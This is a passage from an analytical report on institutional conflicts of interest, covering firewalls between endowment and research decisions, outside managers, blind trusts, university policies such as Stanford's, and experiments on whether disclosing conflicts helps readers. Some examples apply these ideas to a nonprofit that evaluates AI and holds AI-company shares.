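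A university could combine the two approaches. It could apply the auditors' ban, with the same 30-day limit, to any shares it can sell, and keep the committee for stakes it cannot sell. An outside specialist with nothing to gain from the research, chosen by someone other than the university, could decide whether the university's researchers are irreplaceable. The surgeons in the example could still run their first trial, but only if the specialist agreed that training another team would take two years.

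## Separating investment decisions from research decisions

A firewall between the people who choose a university's investments and the people who run its research should make most conflicts harmless in advance, whereas a conflict of interest committee deals with them one at a time.

### Authority, information and reward

A firewall between a university's endowment and its researchers can prevent the endowment's managers from starting, canceling or editing a study, and prevent the researchers from buying or selling the endowment's shares. It can also restrict information, so that the researchers do not know which companies the university holds shares in and the managers do not see unpublished results. It does not remove the university's financial interest, because the university still owns the shares and gains if the companies do well.

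Suppose a university has a $2 billion endowment that includes $40 million of a drug maker's stock. A pharmacologist at the university finds that the company's best-selling drug damages the liver, and the share price falls by 25 percent. The endowment loses $10 million. If the university spends 4.5 percent of its endowment each year, it will have about $450,000 less to spend every year. A firewall between investment and research decisions does not prevent this loss, but it means that the pharmacologist did not know the university owned the stock, and that the investment manager, who did know, had no power to delay the paper.

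To bias a study for the university's benefit, someone must have influence over it and know that the university stands to gain. A good firewall between investment and research decisions leaves almost nobody with both that influence and that knowledge, so a university can test its firewall by looking for people who have both.

Information can also leak from the laboratory to the investment office. A manager who heard about the liver damage before publication could sell the $40 million stake before the share price fell. The sale would let the university profit from knowledge that other investors lacked, and could well be illegal, even though it would not bias the research.

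A university stands to gain the same amount from its shares whichever office manages them. It might hold equity through its licensing office or, at arm's length, through a company that manages its endowment. In *Detecting conflicts not an easy task*, Jennifer Kulynych, a lawyer at the AAMC, called these "the same interest", though they pose different challenges. The university can remove the financial incentive only by giving up the shares.

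### What the associations recommended

In 2001, the AAU task force set a key goal for universities to manage financial and research decisions "separately and independently", which it expected to be hard. It also described a sound endowment firewall, in which the shares belong to the general endowment, the university manages them under its ordinary investment policy, and the trustee committee that oversees them "exercises no control over university programs and operations".

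Decisions about shares a university receives through licensing are often not separate from research decisions, because the office managing the shares may also have research responsibilities. Research also benefits more directly from these shares, since the Bayh-Dole Act requires universities to spend such income on research and education after covering licensing expenses.

The AAMC task force said that deans, department chairs, laboratory heads and IRB chairs should not manage the university's investments or its licensing program. It used "managing investments" to mean the day-to-day choice of stocks and funds. It accepted that the board would normally oversee the choice of investment managers and judge their performance.

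The 2008 joint report turned this into a general principle, which the National Academies' *Institutional Conflicts of Interest* quotes: "research and financial decision-making processes and agents must be separated". Separating the agents is important because a dean who followed one procedure for approving studies and another for buying shares would still know about both.

The 2008 report also admitted that investment and research decisions come together at the top of an institution. The AAMC task force had said the same in 2002, suggesting that they would meet at the level of a president, vice president or provost. According to the National Institutes of Health's *Conflict of Interest Workshop Summary* (2002), Robert Kelch, a medical school dean who had served on the task force, thought at the September 2002 workshop that they could come together at the board of trustees. David Korn of the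 AAMC added that they should not meet as far down as the head of a laboratory.

This is sensible because senior people make fewer detailed decisions. A president responsible for 3,000 studies and 600 investments rarely makes decisions about any single one. A laboratory head who also picked stocks would make both kinds of decision every week.

A university president can choose to get involved in investment decisions. In the late 1980s, one university came to own more than 70 percent of a biotechnology start-up because its president had provided venture capital equal to one-fifth of the endowment. University officials sat on the company's board, and the company conducted research through the university. GAO concluded that the university had improperly mixed its research decisions with its financial decisions about the company. A firewall between the deans and the investment staff would have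 made little difference, since the president had authority over both.

### How can anyone review a holding that nobody knows about?

If a firewall blocks information so completely that nobody knows about both the research and the investments, nobody can notice when the university is testing the product of a company in which it holds equity. The university then can't assess the conflict, tell patients about it, or give a good explanation when a reporter discovers it.

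The model policy in the 2008 report leans toward not informing the conflicts office about investments. It lists five kinds of office that report to the conflicts office but omits the investment office. Columbia University (2014) took a similar approach, excluding any equity held through its investment management company from its definition of the university's financial interests, on the grounds that the company is "sufficiently segregated from the research enterprise".

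Under Northwestern University's *Institutional Conflict of Interest in Research* (2019), the investment office instead shares information about the university's investments with the conflicts office. The fundraising and licensing offices do the same for gifts and start-ups. The conflicts office also reviews proposed studies, grants and contracts, so it can check whether the university owns part of a company that its researchers are about to study. The policy covers holdings of more than $100,000 of stock in a public company and any stake in a private one, whether or not the shares came from licensing. It also applies to research without human subjects.

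If the conflicts office finds a match, it refers the case to a committee, which can make the university sell its shares before the research goes ahead. The policy has one large gap, because it exempts investments that outside managers choose at their own discretion. A university that leaves nearly all its investment choices to such managers would have little to report.

The safest way to run such a system is to let information flow only from the investment office to the conflicts office, though Northwestern's policy does not specify this. Suppose the investment office sends the conflicts office a complete list of its holdings, covering 600 companies, on the first of every month. The conflicts office compares the list with new research proposals and finds that the university owns $3 million of stock in a company whose glucose monitor a professor wants to test. The committee reviews that case.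 The researchers learn nothing about the other 599 companies, and the investment office does not hear about the study.

Sending the conflicts office a full list of the university's holdings is better than answering its questions about individual companies, because the investment manager can guess from such a question that someone is studying the company.

The timing of reports to the conflicts staff also matters. At the University of Minnesota, the purchasing and sponsored projects offices send the staff information about the previous fiscal year, while the licensing office notifies them when it signs a license. Yearly reports may be enough for supplier contracts. But if an investment office reported only once a year, it could buy shares in February and the conflicts staff might not hear about them until a short study was over.

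Even a well-designed system lets some information through when the university holds equity in a company its researchers are studying. The committee can hardly impose conditions on the professor without explaining them, and the AAMC task force wanted the university to disclose any remaining conflict to patients and in publications. The researchers therefore find out about a holding when it is most relevant to their work. An order to sell shares can also tip off the investment manager, who may suspect that the researchers have found something bad. The university can mostly avoid this by selling before the study has produced any results.

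These leaks are an acceptable tradeoff. Columbia's approach keeps more people unaware of the endowment's holdings, but it depends on the firewall working, and nobody would check the endowment for a holding so large or well known that people couldn't realistically be unaware of it.

### Should the licensing office be behind the wall?

Most participants at the NIH workshop, including officials from the Department of Health and Human Services, supported separating research from both investment and licensing, but some objected to isolating the licensing office.

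One objection was that nobody had evidence that moving the office would make universities handle conflicts better. Another came from Christine Maziar, provost of the University of Minnesota, who had previously overseen both research and licensing as a vice president. She disliked the word "firewall" because licensing staff can be among the first to notice a conflict and can help enforce the rules.

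Lita Nelsen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) thought separation could make matters worse. MIT's licensing office reported through the academic administration, and its staff received no bonuses or commissions. Nelsen argued that they saw themselves as part of the university's research and made decisions with its academic mission in mind. She thought that if the university turned the office into an outside business meant to make money, the staff would start to see conflict-of-interest rules as an obstacle.

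Korn replied that the AAMC task force had not considered the separation controversial, because the appearance of a conflict was obvious. Others said the important thing was a working system that kept research apart from financial decisions, however a university arranged its offices.

Korn's reply does not answer the objection about evidence. In 2009, the National Academies still could not find any systematic research on the effects of institutional policies, so neither side could show that its arrangement worked better. Nelsen's argument is strongest for a place like MIT, which did no clinical research. If a licensing officer at a teaching hospital negotiates for shares in a start-up and reports to the official who oversees the trial of its product, the lack of a commission is not very reassuring.

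Maziar's concern is easier to meet because it is about information, while the AAMC's is mainly about authority. Licensing staff can tell the conflicts office about every deal, and can know a great deal about the research, without having any say over who runs a trial or whether it continues. But universities seem to have found it harder or less attractive to separate research from licensing than from investment management. In an AAMC survey that the National Academies cite, only 61 percent of respondents reported separating research from licensing, compared with 94 percent for investment management.

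A university can go further and put its patents in a separate organization. At the workshop, Carl Gulbrandsen described the Wisconsin Alumni Research Foundation, which Professor Harry Steenbock set up in 1925 to commercialize a way of producing vitamin D in food with ultraviolet light. The foundation decides what to patent and license, and it can own stock in start-ups founded by faculty. It does not employ the researchers, and the chancellor is the only university employee among its 18 trustees.

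This arrangement separates authority well, but it did much less to stop information from passing between the foundation and the university, because the foundation's staff consulted university personnel every day about grants and patent policy. The university also still shares in the reward, because the foundation gives it a grant every year. The workshop's participants discussed whether the arrangement solved the problem, apparently without reaching an answer. The AAU's definition of a conflict would still cover shares held by such a foundation.

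### A holding everyone has read about

Some holdings are public from the start, and others become public without warning, as the Cleveland Clinic's did when reporters revealed it in 2005. The University of Illinois System's investments are public information, but it still relies on separating its investment decisions from its research, along with outside managers and a highly diversified portfolio.

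Once researchers know about a holding, the firewall only prevents investment and research staff from controlling each other's decisions, so the size of the potential reward matters much more. The pharmacologist's department might receive 1 percent of what the endowment pays out. If the $40 million stake loses a quarter of its value, the department loses about $4,500 a year, which gives the pharmacologist little reason to hide evidence of liver damage. If the stake were $600 million, the department would lose about $67,500 a year, enough to pay a junior researcher. The president would have to make up $6.75 million a year and explain the loss to the trustees.

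Illinois's reliance on separation is therefore reasonable as long as its portfolio is diversified. If a holding is large and well known, a university should assume that its researchers know about it and send any study of that company to the conflicts committee. The same applies to a nonprofit that has publicly announced a large gift of shares, because it can't then claim that its researchers don't know what it owns.

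### A board that decides both

The AAU's description of a sound firewall requires an investment committee with no control over the university's programs. Any committee of trustees would have difficulty meeting a strict reading of this requirement, because its members also sit on the full board, which has power over all those programs. This is usually a minor problem at a university, because the trustees approve a budget and appoint a president but seldom decide whether a particular study goes ahead.

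Having the same people make investment and research decisions is a bigger problem at a nonprofit whose board sets the research agenda. Seven directors might vote in the morning to keep $5 million of shares in an AI company and in the afternoon on whether to spend the next year testing that company's models. They could choose to study government policy instead, for reasons that sound good. An outsider would find this harder to detect than a biased result, since there would be no study to examine.

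The board could put three directors in charge of the investments and keep them out of research decisions about the companies involved. The other four would receive reports showing only the portfolio's total value and how it is split between stocks, bonds and cash. This would work for an ordinary portfolio, but not for the $5 million stake if all seven directors had voted to accept the gift, because the four who decide about research would already know about it. The board would then have to sell the shares or let someone outside the board decide whether the research should go ahead.

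### A staff too small to divide

At a nonprofit with six employees, one director may hire the researchers, approve their reports and have access to the brokerage account. The employee who opens the mail probably knows what the organization owns. The AAMC task force warned that separating investment decisions from research decisions is harder when an institution manages its investments internally, and it was considering institutions with thousands of employees.

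Recusal won't help much either. Northwestern accepts that keeping an official with a personal financial interest away from a project may be enough, but this assumes somebody else can take over. The AAMC task force recognized that recusal fails when it would prevent officials from doing their jobs, and said they might then have to sell their shares or leave their posts. If an organization exists to study the largest AI companies, a director who withdrew from all research on them might have very little work left to oversee.

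A small organization can avoid some of the problem by adopting a rule, before any gift arrives, that it will sell all donated stock on the first day it is allowed to. The director then has no authority over the timing and can't hold the shares in the hope that a favorable report will raise the price.

The rule is much less useful when the organization has to wait to sell its shares. If a nonprofit with a $2 million annual budget receives $6 million of shares that it can't sell for six months, everyone on staff knows that three years of funding depend on the price. A firewall can't do much about that. It would be safer to postpone any report on the company until the shares are sold, or to ask another organization to write it.

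## Delegating investment decisions to outside managers

An organization too small to separate its investment staff from its researchers can hire an outside manager to invest its money. Many universities also do this, and some of their conflict-of-interest policies treat whatever the manager buys as harmless. That is usually reasonable for investments the manager chose, but much less so for shares the organization already owned when the manager took over.

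### Four ways to delegate

A university can hire several outside fund managers and let each invest part of the endowment. De Montfort University's *investment policy*, for example, lets outside managers buy and sell particular securities "in the University's name". The university owns those securities directly, so its finance staff can look them up. If a university instead invests in a pooled fund, it owns a share of the fund and may learn little about its holdings. Either way, the university must still choose the managers and decide how much money each one gets.

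An organization can delegate investment decisions by hiring a firm to act as its investment office. Under the University of Puget Sound's *Policy Pooled Endowment Investments* (2025), a committee may retain an outside firm to run the endowment from day to day "on a discretionary basis". The firm also advises the committee on the investment policy that the firm must follow. This arrangement suits organizations that can't afford their own investment staff.

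In a blind trust, an independent trustee manages the assets and does not tell the owner what it buys. *The Qualified Trust Program*, a pamphlet by the Office of Government Ethics, describes the best-known rules, which apply to US government officials. Under these rules, the trustee must be a financial institution, such as a bank, that has never been the owner's investment adviser. The owner can withdraw cash, but the trustee tells them only the trust's total value each quarter.

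Finally, an organization can put its endowment in a separate legal entity. The Gates Foundation, which funds global health programs, did this in October 2006 (Gates Foundation, *Foundation Trust*, 2023). The foundation makes the grants, and the Gates Foundation Trust owns and invests the money that pays for them. The foundation still has less to spend if the trust's investments do badly.

### Stanford's rules

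Stanford University's *Institutional Conflict of Interest in Research Involving Human Subjects* (2005, last revised July 14, 2026) has different rules for different pools of money. Most of the endowment is in the Merged Pool, and the Stanford Management Company invests nearly all of that pool through outside fund managers. The policy doesn't treat anything these managers buy as an institutional conflict. Stanford reasons that the managers choose investments independently and have no influence over research, and that university leaders outside the management company and its board don't know what the managers hold.

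The exemption has no size limit. If the managers held $2 billion of a drug company's shares for Stanford, and Stanford's doctors were testing the company's drugs, the policy would still not treat the shares as a conflict.

The management company also makes a few investments itself. Its firewall is supposed to ensure that staff choose these investments without knowing about the university's human subjects research.

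Several Stanford schools and departments, including the engineering and law schools, have their own funds that invest in start-ups. Volunteer boards of venture capitalists and other experts recommend the investments, but the head of the school or department, or a designee, approves each one. A dean could therefore approve buying shares in a start-up and also supervise the professor who tests its product. The university's chief conflicts officer reviews these holdings once the funds' combined investment in a company reaches $150,000, if the company sells something researchers could test on people, such as a drug or a medical device.

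The $150,000 threshold applies to what the funds paid for the shares, which may be very different from their current value. Suppose the engineering school's fund pays $100,000 for 1 percent of a start-up that makes heart monitors. If later investors dilute that stake to 0.5 percent but the company grows to be worth $4 billion, the shares are worth $20 million and are still exempt from review. A threshold based on current value would make them subject to it.

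Stanford University's *Procedure on Institutional Conflict of Interest in Research Involving Human Subjects* (2026) has a separate rule for donated shares. The rule covers gifts of any equity in a private company, or at least 1 percent of a public company, if the company uses Stanford's intellectual property in a product that the university is testing on human subjects. The finance office reports these gifts to the chief conflicts officer, and the university normally sells the shares "as soon as possible".

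This rule does not cover some large gifts. If a founder gave Stanford $30 million of shares in a private company whose device Stanford surgeons were testing, the rule would apply only if the device used a Stanford invention. The 1 percent minimum is also very high for a large company. A gift of $400 million of shares in a public company worth $50 billion would be exempt even if the company's product came from a Stanford laboratory.

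Stanford's chief conflicts officer can settle simple cases and sends complex ones to a committee. The committee can recommend stopping the research, ending Stanford's financial relationship with the company, or managing the conflict, and the vice provost and dean of research makes the final decision. The policy covers only human subjects research and some exchanges of health data, so it usually wouldn't apply to a Stanford computer scientist who tested an AI model for dangerous abilities.

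### What Stanford changed in 2026

An earlier version of Stanford University's *Institutional Conflict of Interest in Research Involving Human Subjects* tried to eliminate the conflict that arose when the university's researchers tested a product it had licensed. An independent third party normally took over Stanford's shares and royalty rights when testing began. Stanford would not get the proceeds until ten years after it published the results or the trial ended. The third party would not see unpublished results, and Stanford would not know whether the third party had sold the shares.

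That last piece of secrecy hid almost nothing. The same policy barred the third party from selling during those years unless a merger, bankruptcy or similar event forced it to, so anyone who read the policy could tell that Stanford probably still owned the shares.

The delay was more useful, since a dean has less reason to favor a company if the money will arrive after the dean retires. But the lockbox opened immediately if an American regulator approved the product for sale, so a successful trial could bring Stanford its money years early. The university therefore stood to gain from a good result throughout the trial, although it could fairly point out that the regulator would have checked the evidence before the lockbox opened.

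Stanford's 2026 revision ended the automatic lockbox. Stanford describes the change as replacing "rigid investment and royalty restrictions" with management suited to the risk. The university can now keep shares it received through licensing, under a management plan, while its researchers test the product.

Several other rules became looser too. The management company previously had a policy against buying individual stocks directly. People from outside the university had to choose the school funds' investments without advice from any employee, and a senior official had to check this. The old rule on gifts had no 1 percent minimum. The conflicts committee had to include a member of the public, which is now optional.

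The earlier policy applied only to research that needed approval from a review board panel. The revision also covers research exempt from such approval and some transfers of sensitive health data. For example, if Stanford licensed software to a start-up in exchange for shares and then gave it patient records, the conflicts officer would have to review the arrangement even if nobody was running a trial. The policy now also covers programs that fund promising inventions in return for equity. The committee can also review the university's own holdings, which it had mostly not done before because the lockbox was supposed to handle them.

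Under the new procedure, the licensing office informs the chief conflicts officer when a licensed product enters human research. It used to inform the management company, partly so that the company would not buy shares in the business that held the license. But those notices revealed research to the investment staff that a firewall should have hidden from them.

The new policy is not clearly weaker overall. It lets Stanford end a conflict by selling the shares, whereas the lockbox preserved the conflict for years. But the new policy relies much more on the judgment of Stanford's own officials, who may prefer to keep a valuable holding.

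### Does the outsider really choose?

The argument for exempting delegated investments is that an outside manager picks them without regard to the university's research, and the people in charge of the research don't know what the manager picked. If both claims are true, the investments can hardly affect the research. The exemption also saves a great deal of work. Inside Higher Ed reported in 2008 that a university that wants to find all its institutional conflicts has to match every stock in its endowment, along with its gifts, start-ups and officials' finances, against every research project on campus.

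Ordinary fund managers mostly do choose investments independently of the university, since they have many clients and little interest in any one university's trials. But a client can still influence them. Stanford's earlier policy, for example, let its management company give managers a list of stocks they could not buy. A client can also replace its managers, so they might well comply if a university hinted that it wanted to keep its shares in a local start-up.

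Federal blind trusts in the United States limit the owner's influence over the trustee. The owner can describe general investment objectives but can't ask for or rule out particular investments, and the Office of Government Ethics must approve every message to the trustee in advance. A university or nonprofit could write similar terms into a contract, but it would have to find someone to enforce them.

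Cascade Asset Management Company manages the Gates Foundation's endowment, and the foundation describes Cascade's investment managers as "not directly affiliated with the foundation". The foundation's board and staff have no influence over investments, "with the exception of Bill". Bill Gates is the trustee of the trust that holds the endowment and also sits on the foundation's board, so he can influence both investments and grants. The legal separation therefore protects program officers from pressure by the investment managers, but not from pressure by Gates.

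### Do the researchers really not know?

The foundation's staff have no inside information about the trust's investments, but they can read its public filings. *Warren Buffett Stopped Giving Bill Gates's Foundation Berkshire Shares* (Phillips, 2026) describes the quarterly report that the trust filed with the SEC in November 2026. At the end of September, the trust held $29.89 billion of listed stock, including 12,449,307 shares of Berkshire Hathaway, Warren Buffett's conglomerate, and 20,513,066 shares of Waste Management, a trash collection company. At the prices implied by the trust's recent sales, those two holdings made up about a third of the total.

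Investing through fund managers hides a university's holdings from its researchers better than a separate trust does. A manager's filing combines the shares of all its clients, so a researcher can't tell which ones belong to the university. Private holdings don't appear in these filings. It is therefore plausible that researchers don't know about most of what Stanford's managers buy, except when a newspaper reports that the university owns part of a famous AI company.

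Delegation also doesn't remove conflicts over assets the organization already owned. Under the federal rules on blind trusts, only the assets that the trustee buys later are blind. An official who puts $500,000 of an oil company's stock into a qualified blind trust still has a conflict over that stock until the trustee reports having sold it or reduced it to less than $1,000. According to the regulation's text on FindLaw, this is because the official knows what went into the trust and could still be influenced by it.

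Suppose an AI evaluator's $60 million endowment consists of $36 million in shares of one AI company, donated by a single donor, and $24 million in ordinary investments. The evaluator puts everything into a blind trust and continues testing the company's models. Its director knows about the shares because the director accepted them. If the shares are under a lockup, the director also knows that the trustee can't have sold them yet.

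Keeping quiet about later sales wouldn't help much, because the director could infer them from the trust's total value in the quarterly report. Suppose the company's share price falls by 40 percent in one quarter while other investments stay flat. If the trustee still has the whole block, the report will show that the trust has shrunk from $60 million to $45.6 million. If the trustee had already sold the block and bought other investments, the report would show about $60 million.

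Even in government, few people use these trusts. The Office of Government Ethics calls them burdensome and expensive, and most officials find it simpler to sell the conflicting shares or move the money into diversified funds. The office also warns that a trust is generally a poor choice for people whose duties concern only a few industries. An organization that studies AI companies has this problem, because the shares it most needs to sell are in the one industry it studies.

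### How much does the organization stand to lose?

The government's second kind of trust for officials, the qualified diversified trust, works even if they know every asset they put in. No single asset may make up more than 5 percent of the initial portfolio, and no industry or region more than 20 percent. All the assets must be easy to sell. The official can't put in securities of a company that does substantial business in the official's main area of responsibility.

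According to the Office of Government Ethics' *Executive Branch Qualified Trusts* (2012), an official's decisions are unlikely to have much effect on the total value of a diversified portfolio. This justification depends on the size of the holdings, but Stanford's exemption for outside managers applies regardless of size. A very large endowment will often meet a 5 percent limit on any single holding without trying, but an organization that has received one huge gift of stock may far exceed it.

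The hypothetical evaluator has 60 percent of its endowment in one company. If the company loses half its value, the evaluator loses 30 percent of its endowment, or $18 million, whether its director, an outside firm or a blind trustee manages the shares.

The table shows the same loss for smaller holdings, assuming that the evaluator has moved the rest of the $60 million into investments that don't change in value. The last column is based on the evaluator spending 4.5 percent of its endowment each year.

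| Weight of the company | Value of the shares | Loss if the price halves | Cut in annual spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | $36 million | $18 million (30%) | $810,000 |
| 20% | $12 million | $6 million (10%) | $270,000 |
| 5% | $3 million | $1.5 million (2.5%) | $67,500 |
| 2% | $1.2 million | $0.6 million (1%) | $27,000 |

A director who might have to cut $810,000 from a $2.7 million annual budget has a strong reason to fear publishing a damaging report. At a weight of 2 percent, the cut would be $27,000, which the evaluator could probably absorb by postponing a computer purchase. Few reports would halve a large company's value, but even a 10 percent fall would cost the evaluator $3.6 million at the higher weight.

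A limit on each company isn't enough if the companies' share prices rise and fall together. Suppose the evaluator sells most of the block and keeps 2 percent of its endowment in each of ten AI companies. A report that exposes a flaw common to all their models might lower all ten share prices by 30 percent. The evaluator would lose 6 percent of its endowment, or $3.6 million, although no single holding was large. The 20 percent limit per industry would allow this portfolio, but the ban on companies in the evaluator's own field would rule out all ten holdings.

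Foundations commonly hold large blocks of gifted stock, since their money often comes from one company's founder. *Global Health Philanthropy and Institutional Relationships* (Stuckler, Basu and McKee, 2011) examined five large American foundations that fund health work. The W. K. Kellogg Foundation held $4.1 billion of stock in Kellogg, the cereal and snack company. Berkshire Hathaway made up 49.75 percent of the Gates trust's stock portfolio in 2010, mainly because of gifts from Buffett.

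The trust owned about $510 million of Coca-Cola stock directly and about $319 million more indirectly, through its 3.19 percent stake in Berkshire, which held $10 billion of Coca-Cola. Stuckler and colleagues worried about such holdings because food companies' products affect public health. They found that foundations' conflict-of-interest rules for employees did not always extend to the endowment, and they doubted that disclosure and recusal by employees were enough.

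By September 2026 Berkshire's share of the trust's stock portfolio had fallen to about a fifth. One reason is that a condition Buffett set in 2006 requires the foundation to spend the value of each year's gift in addition to its normal payout, and the trust sells shares to pay for this. Buffett gave 9,433,839 shares in June 2025, and the trust sold them in four equal quarterly portions. He then left the foundation out of his 2026 gifts, according to a July report (Revell, 2026, *Warren Buffett excludes Gates Foundation from his annual donations of Berkshire stock*). Phillips calculates that the remaining Berkshire shares would be gone by early 2028 if the trust kept selling at its latest pace.

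A donor can also make the problem worse by asking the recipient to keep the shares. In 2001, the AAU task force described an adequate endowment firewall as covering only shares that a university managed "with no special restrictions or considerations". Shares that the donor wants kept would not qualify, even if an outside manager managed them.

If the donor allows a sale, an outside manager can reduce the exposure but won't necessarily do so. If the contract leaves every investment decision to the manager, a manager who expects the AI company to do well may keep all $36 million of its shares. To reduce the holding to 2 percent of the portfolio, the manager has to sell $34.8 million of the shares and invest the proceeds elsewhere. The evaluator can require this in the contract before the manager takes over, with a deadline that depends only on when the lockup ends.

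## Disclosing holdings

A contract that requires an outside manager to sell a large block of shares by a fixed date reassures readers only if they know about it. Until the sale, they also need to know that the organization owns the shares. Disclosure is less restrictive than the other safeguards because the organization can keep both the shares and the research. It is less clear whether disclosure helps, since in several experiments it left people worse off.

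### Reporting and disclosure

The 2008 joint report uses *reporting* to mean telling one's own institution about a financial interest, and *disclosure* to mean telling people outside it. A dean who lists $60,000 of a drug company's stock on a form for the conflicts office has reported it, but the patients in the company's trial won't know about it until someone discloses it.

The US government reverses these terms. Under its 2011 rule on researchers' personal conflicts, a scientist "discloses" shares to the university, and the university "reports" them to a federal agency or the public. The AAMC's *Implementing the Final Rule on Financial Conflicts of Interest* (2012), which collects universities' plans for complying with the rule, follows the federal usage and notes the reversal.

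An institution can disclose only what somebody has reported. The 2011 rule made universities, not scientists, responsible for deciding which financial interests relate to a study. Some universities that the AAMC consulted wanted to collect every interest because they doubted that researchers would reliably judge which ones were related. But someone has to read all the reports, and one university expected their number to triple just because the rule lowered the threshold for shares and payments from $10,000 to $5,000.

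Journals rely on authors to disclose conflicts of interest, and according to *Moving towards less biased research*, their disclosure policies miss many ties between researchers and companies. An institution's own shares are even easier to miss, because an author can't list a holding that the investment office has never mentioned. Someone who knows about the holding therefore has to check the manuscript as well.

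### Whom to tell, and how much

The 2008 report would have a university disclose a conflict to several groups, each of which can use the information differently:

- Research subjects can decline to take part.
- Journal editors can print the information and choose reviewers with more care.
- Audiences at talks can ask harder questions.
- Funders can insist on extra safeguards or pay someone else to do the study.
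- Colleagues on the project, including those at other hospitals, can watch for decisions that favor the company.

The timing matters as much as the list. A patient who learns about the shares from the published article has already had the surgery.

The guidance is less demanding about detail. For researchers' personal interests, the AAMC's 2001 guidelines left the wording of a consent form to the IRB. The form was to explain that a committee had reviewed the interest and allowed it under oversight, and that neither the committee nor the IRB thought it added significant risk. A hospital could do all this without telling volunteers whether its stake was worth $5,000 or $40 million. The 2011 federal rule goes further for individuals but does not cover the university's own shares. For an individual's interest, a university must make public the company's name, the nature of the interest and its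 approximate value, in bands that rise in steps of $50,000 above $100,000.

The 2008 report paired disclosure with management plans because, in its view, disclosure alone was very rarely adequate and readers were unlikely to be able to correct for what they were told. *Doctors' Conflict-of-Interest; What it Looks Like and What to do About it* quotes Jerome Kassirer, a former editor of the New England Journal of Medicine, on one reason for this. He says only a highly specialized expert can easily spot a biased opinion, so everyone else has to guess at the author's motives.

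### The coin jar experiment

In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) tested whether people can correct for a conflict of interest once they know about it. Cain's doctoral dissertation of the same title gives the fullest account. The experimenters recruited 147 students and asked some of them to guess the value of six jars of coins, after seeing each jar for about ten seconds from three feet away. Other students, the advisers, examined the jars closely, knew that each held between $10 and $30, and wrote down a suggested value for a guesser to read.

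In all three groups, guessers earned more for accurately guessing the value of the jars, which averaged $18.16. Advisers in one group also earned more when the guess was accurate. In the other two groups, advisers earned more when the guess was too high. Guessers in only one of those two groups knew this, from a large, bold note under the advice.

| | Adviser paid for accuracy | Conflict hidden | Conflict disclosed |
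|---|---|---|---|
| Average advice | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Advice minus adviser's own private estimate | $0.82 | $3.32 | $7.10 |
| Average guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Average size of the guesser's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Guesser's earnings per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

Disclosure raised the advice by $4.00, while the gap between advice and guess grew by only about $2.50. The guessers therefore discounted the advice more, but not enough to offset the extra exaggeration. They made larger errors and earned less, although the difference in earnings narrowly missed statistical significance.

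The nearly perfect average guess in the last column is misleading. Students tended to undervalue the jars even when nobody had a reason to mislead them, so inflated advice sometimes pushed their guesses closer to the true value by accident. Individual guesses were more scattered when the guessers knew about the conflict, which is why the errors were larger.

A second experiment dealt with the first problem by using something people could judge better. The 261 participants advised on or estimated the sale prices of four houses in Pittsburgh. Each adviser kept the same partner for four rounds and disclosed the conflict by hand. This time the estimators discounted the advice significantly, which moved their estimates closer to the real prices. They still earned less when they knew about the conflict, because disclosure again led advisers to exaggerate more, according to *The Limits of Transparency*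 (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011).

The experimenters suggested that advisers may exaggerate because they expect readers to discount their advice, or because they feel entitled to exaggerate after giving fair warning. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) reports follow-up studies that support the second explanation and partly support the first. Many advisers who changed their advice after disclosure made it more biased, but a smaller group toned it down because they expected readers to discount advice that was too obviously exaggerated. Participants also judged it less unethical to mislead someone who had received a disclosure.

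Readers have trouble ignoring a number even when they know it is worthless. Cain describes a test in which 112 students estimated facts such as the US population, then 281 million, after seeing a suggestion that was 50 percent too high or too low. Some were told that the suggestion came from a person trying to push their answer up or down, and others that it was random. The warnings made no significant difference, and students still shifted their answers toward the suggestions.

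### When disclosure sounds like a request

In *The Burden of Disclosure*, Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found a different problem. They recruited 240 people in Pittsburgh and paired each adviser with a chooser, who could roll one of two dice for small prizes. In a pretest, 98 percent of people preferred die A's prizes, and people were willing to pay about three times as much for them as for die B's. But most advisers got their own roll only if the chooser picked die B.

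When a conflicted adviser recommended die B, 53 percent of choosers took it if they didn't know about the conflict, compared with 81 percent if the adviser disclosed it. Those who knew about the conflict trusted the advice less but felt more pressure to follow it, because the adviser was watching and they knew the adviser would lose a prize if they refused.

The pressure fell when the disclosure came from someone else, when people could decide in private, and when they could change their minds later. A patient may find it awkward to refuse to join a clinical trial after the surgeon says that the hospital will profit from it. It would be better for someone outside the surgical team to explain the hospital's shares and for the patient to decide at home.

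A person reading a report alone feels little of this pressure. The coin jar results are more relevant to published research, but they don't fully apply either. The advisers in that experiment kept the money themselves, whereas a researcher whose employer owns shares may gain almost nothing when the price rises. A director whose budget depends on the shares is in a position more like the advisers'.

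### What later studies found

*Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (Cain and Banker, 2020) describes later experiments in which disclosure reduced bias. Koch and Schmidt found this effect when readers got feedback and advisers could build reputations, and Church and Kuang found it when readers could punish bad advice. Cain and Banker reply that these experiments made lying unrealistically easy to detect. Koch and Schmidt's advisers knew the true value within a very narrow range, so feedback often exposed bad advice as a deliberate lie. In Church and Kuang's experiment, a reader who chose to punish bad advice always succeeded.

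Cain is defending earlier work, but the reply is convincing for AI research. If an evaluator rates a model's risk "moderate" when other experts would have said "high", it is hard to show that the evaluator lied, and the evaluator may sincerely believe the lower rating. Reputation may not be enough anyway. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy ran another coin jar experiment with advisers who had reputations to protect, and concluded that compulsory disclosure can still make matters worse.

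Disclosure works better when people can avoid the conflict. In three experiments published in 2014, Sah and Loewenstein found that advisers who had to disclose conflicts of interest often turned them down so that they would have nothing to report. This may be the main benefit of disclosure for an organization deciding whether to keep a gift of shares, because a director who will have to mention the shares on the first page of every report has a good reason to sell them.

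Readers trust research less when they know of a conflict of interest. Barrios, Lancieri and colleagues (2025), in *The Conflict-of-Interest Discount in the Marketplace of Ideas*, surveyed economists and a representative sample of Americans and found that a conflict reduced trust in a paper's findings by 28 percent on average. They also estimated that a conflicted paper is worth only 61 percent as much to readers as one without a conflict. But readers who apply an average discount will trust an honest paper too little and a rigged one far too much, because they can't tell from the disclosure which kind they have.

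Readers can also distrust advice too much, a problem Sah and Feiler (2020) examined in *The Disclosure Penalty and the Altruistic Signal*. *'You feel like you've been duped'*, a British study of doctors' declarations, summarizes experiments in which trust fell even though the advice was good and the adviser's interests matched the client's. It also describes an American test in which patients were sent a letter about their doctors' conflicts of interest. Overall trust did not change, and about a fifth of the patients who remembered the letter three months later said they trusted their doctor more.

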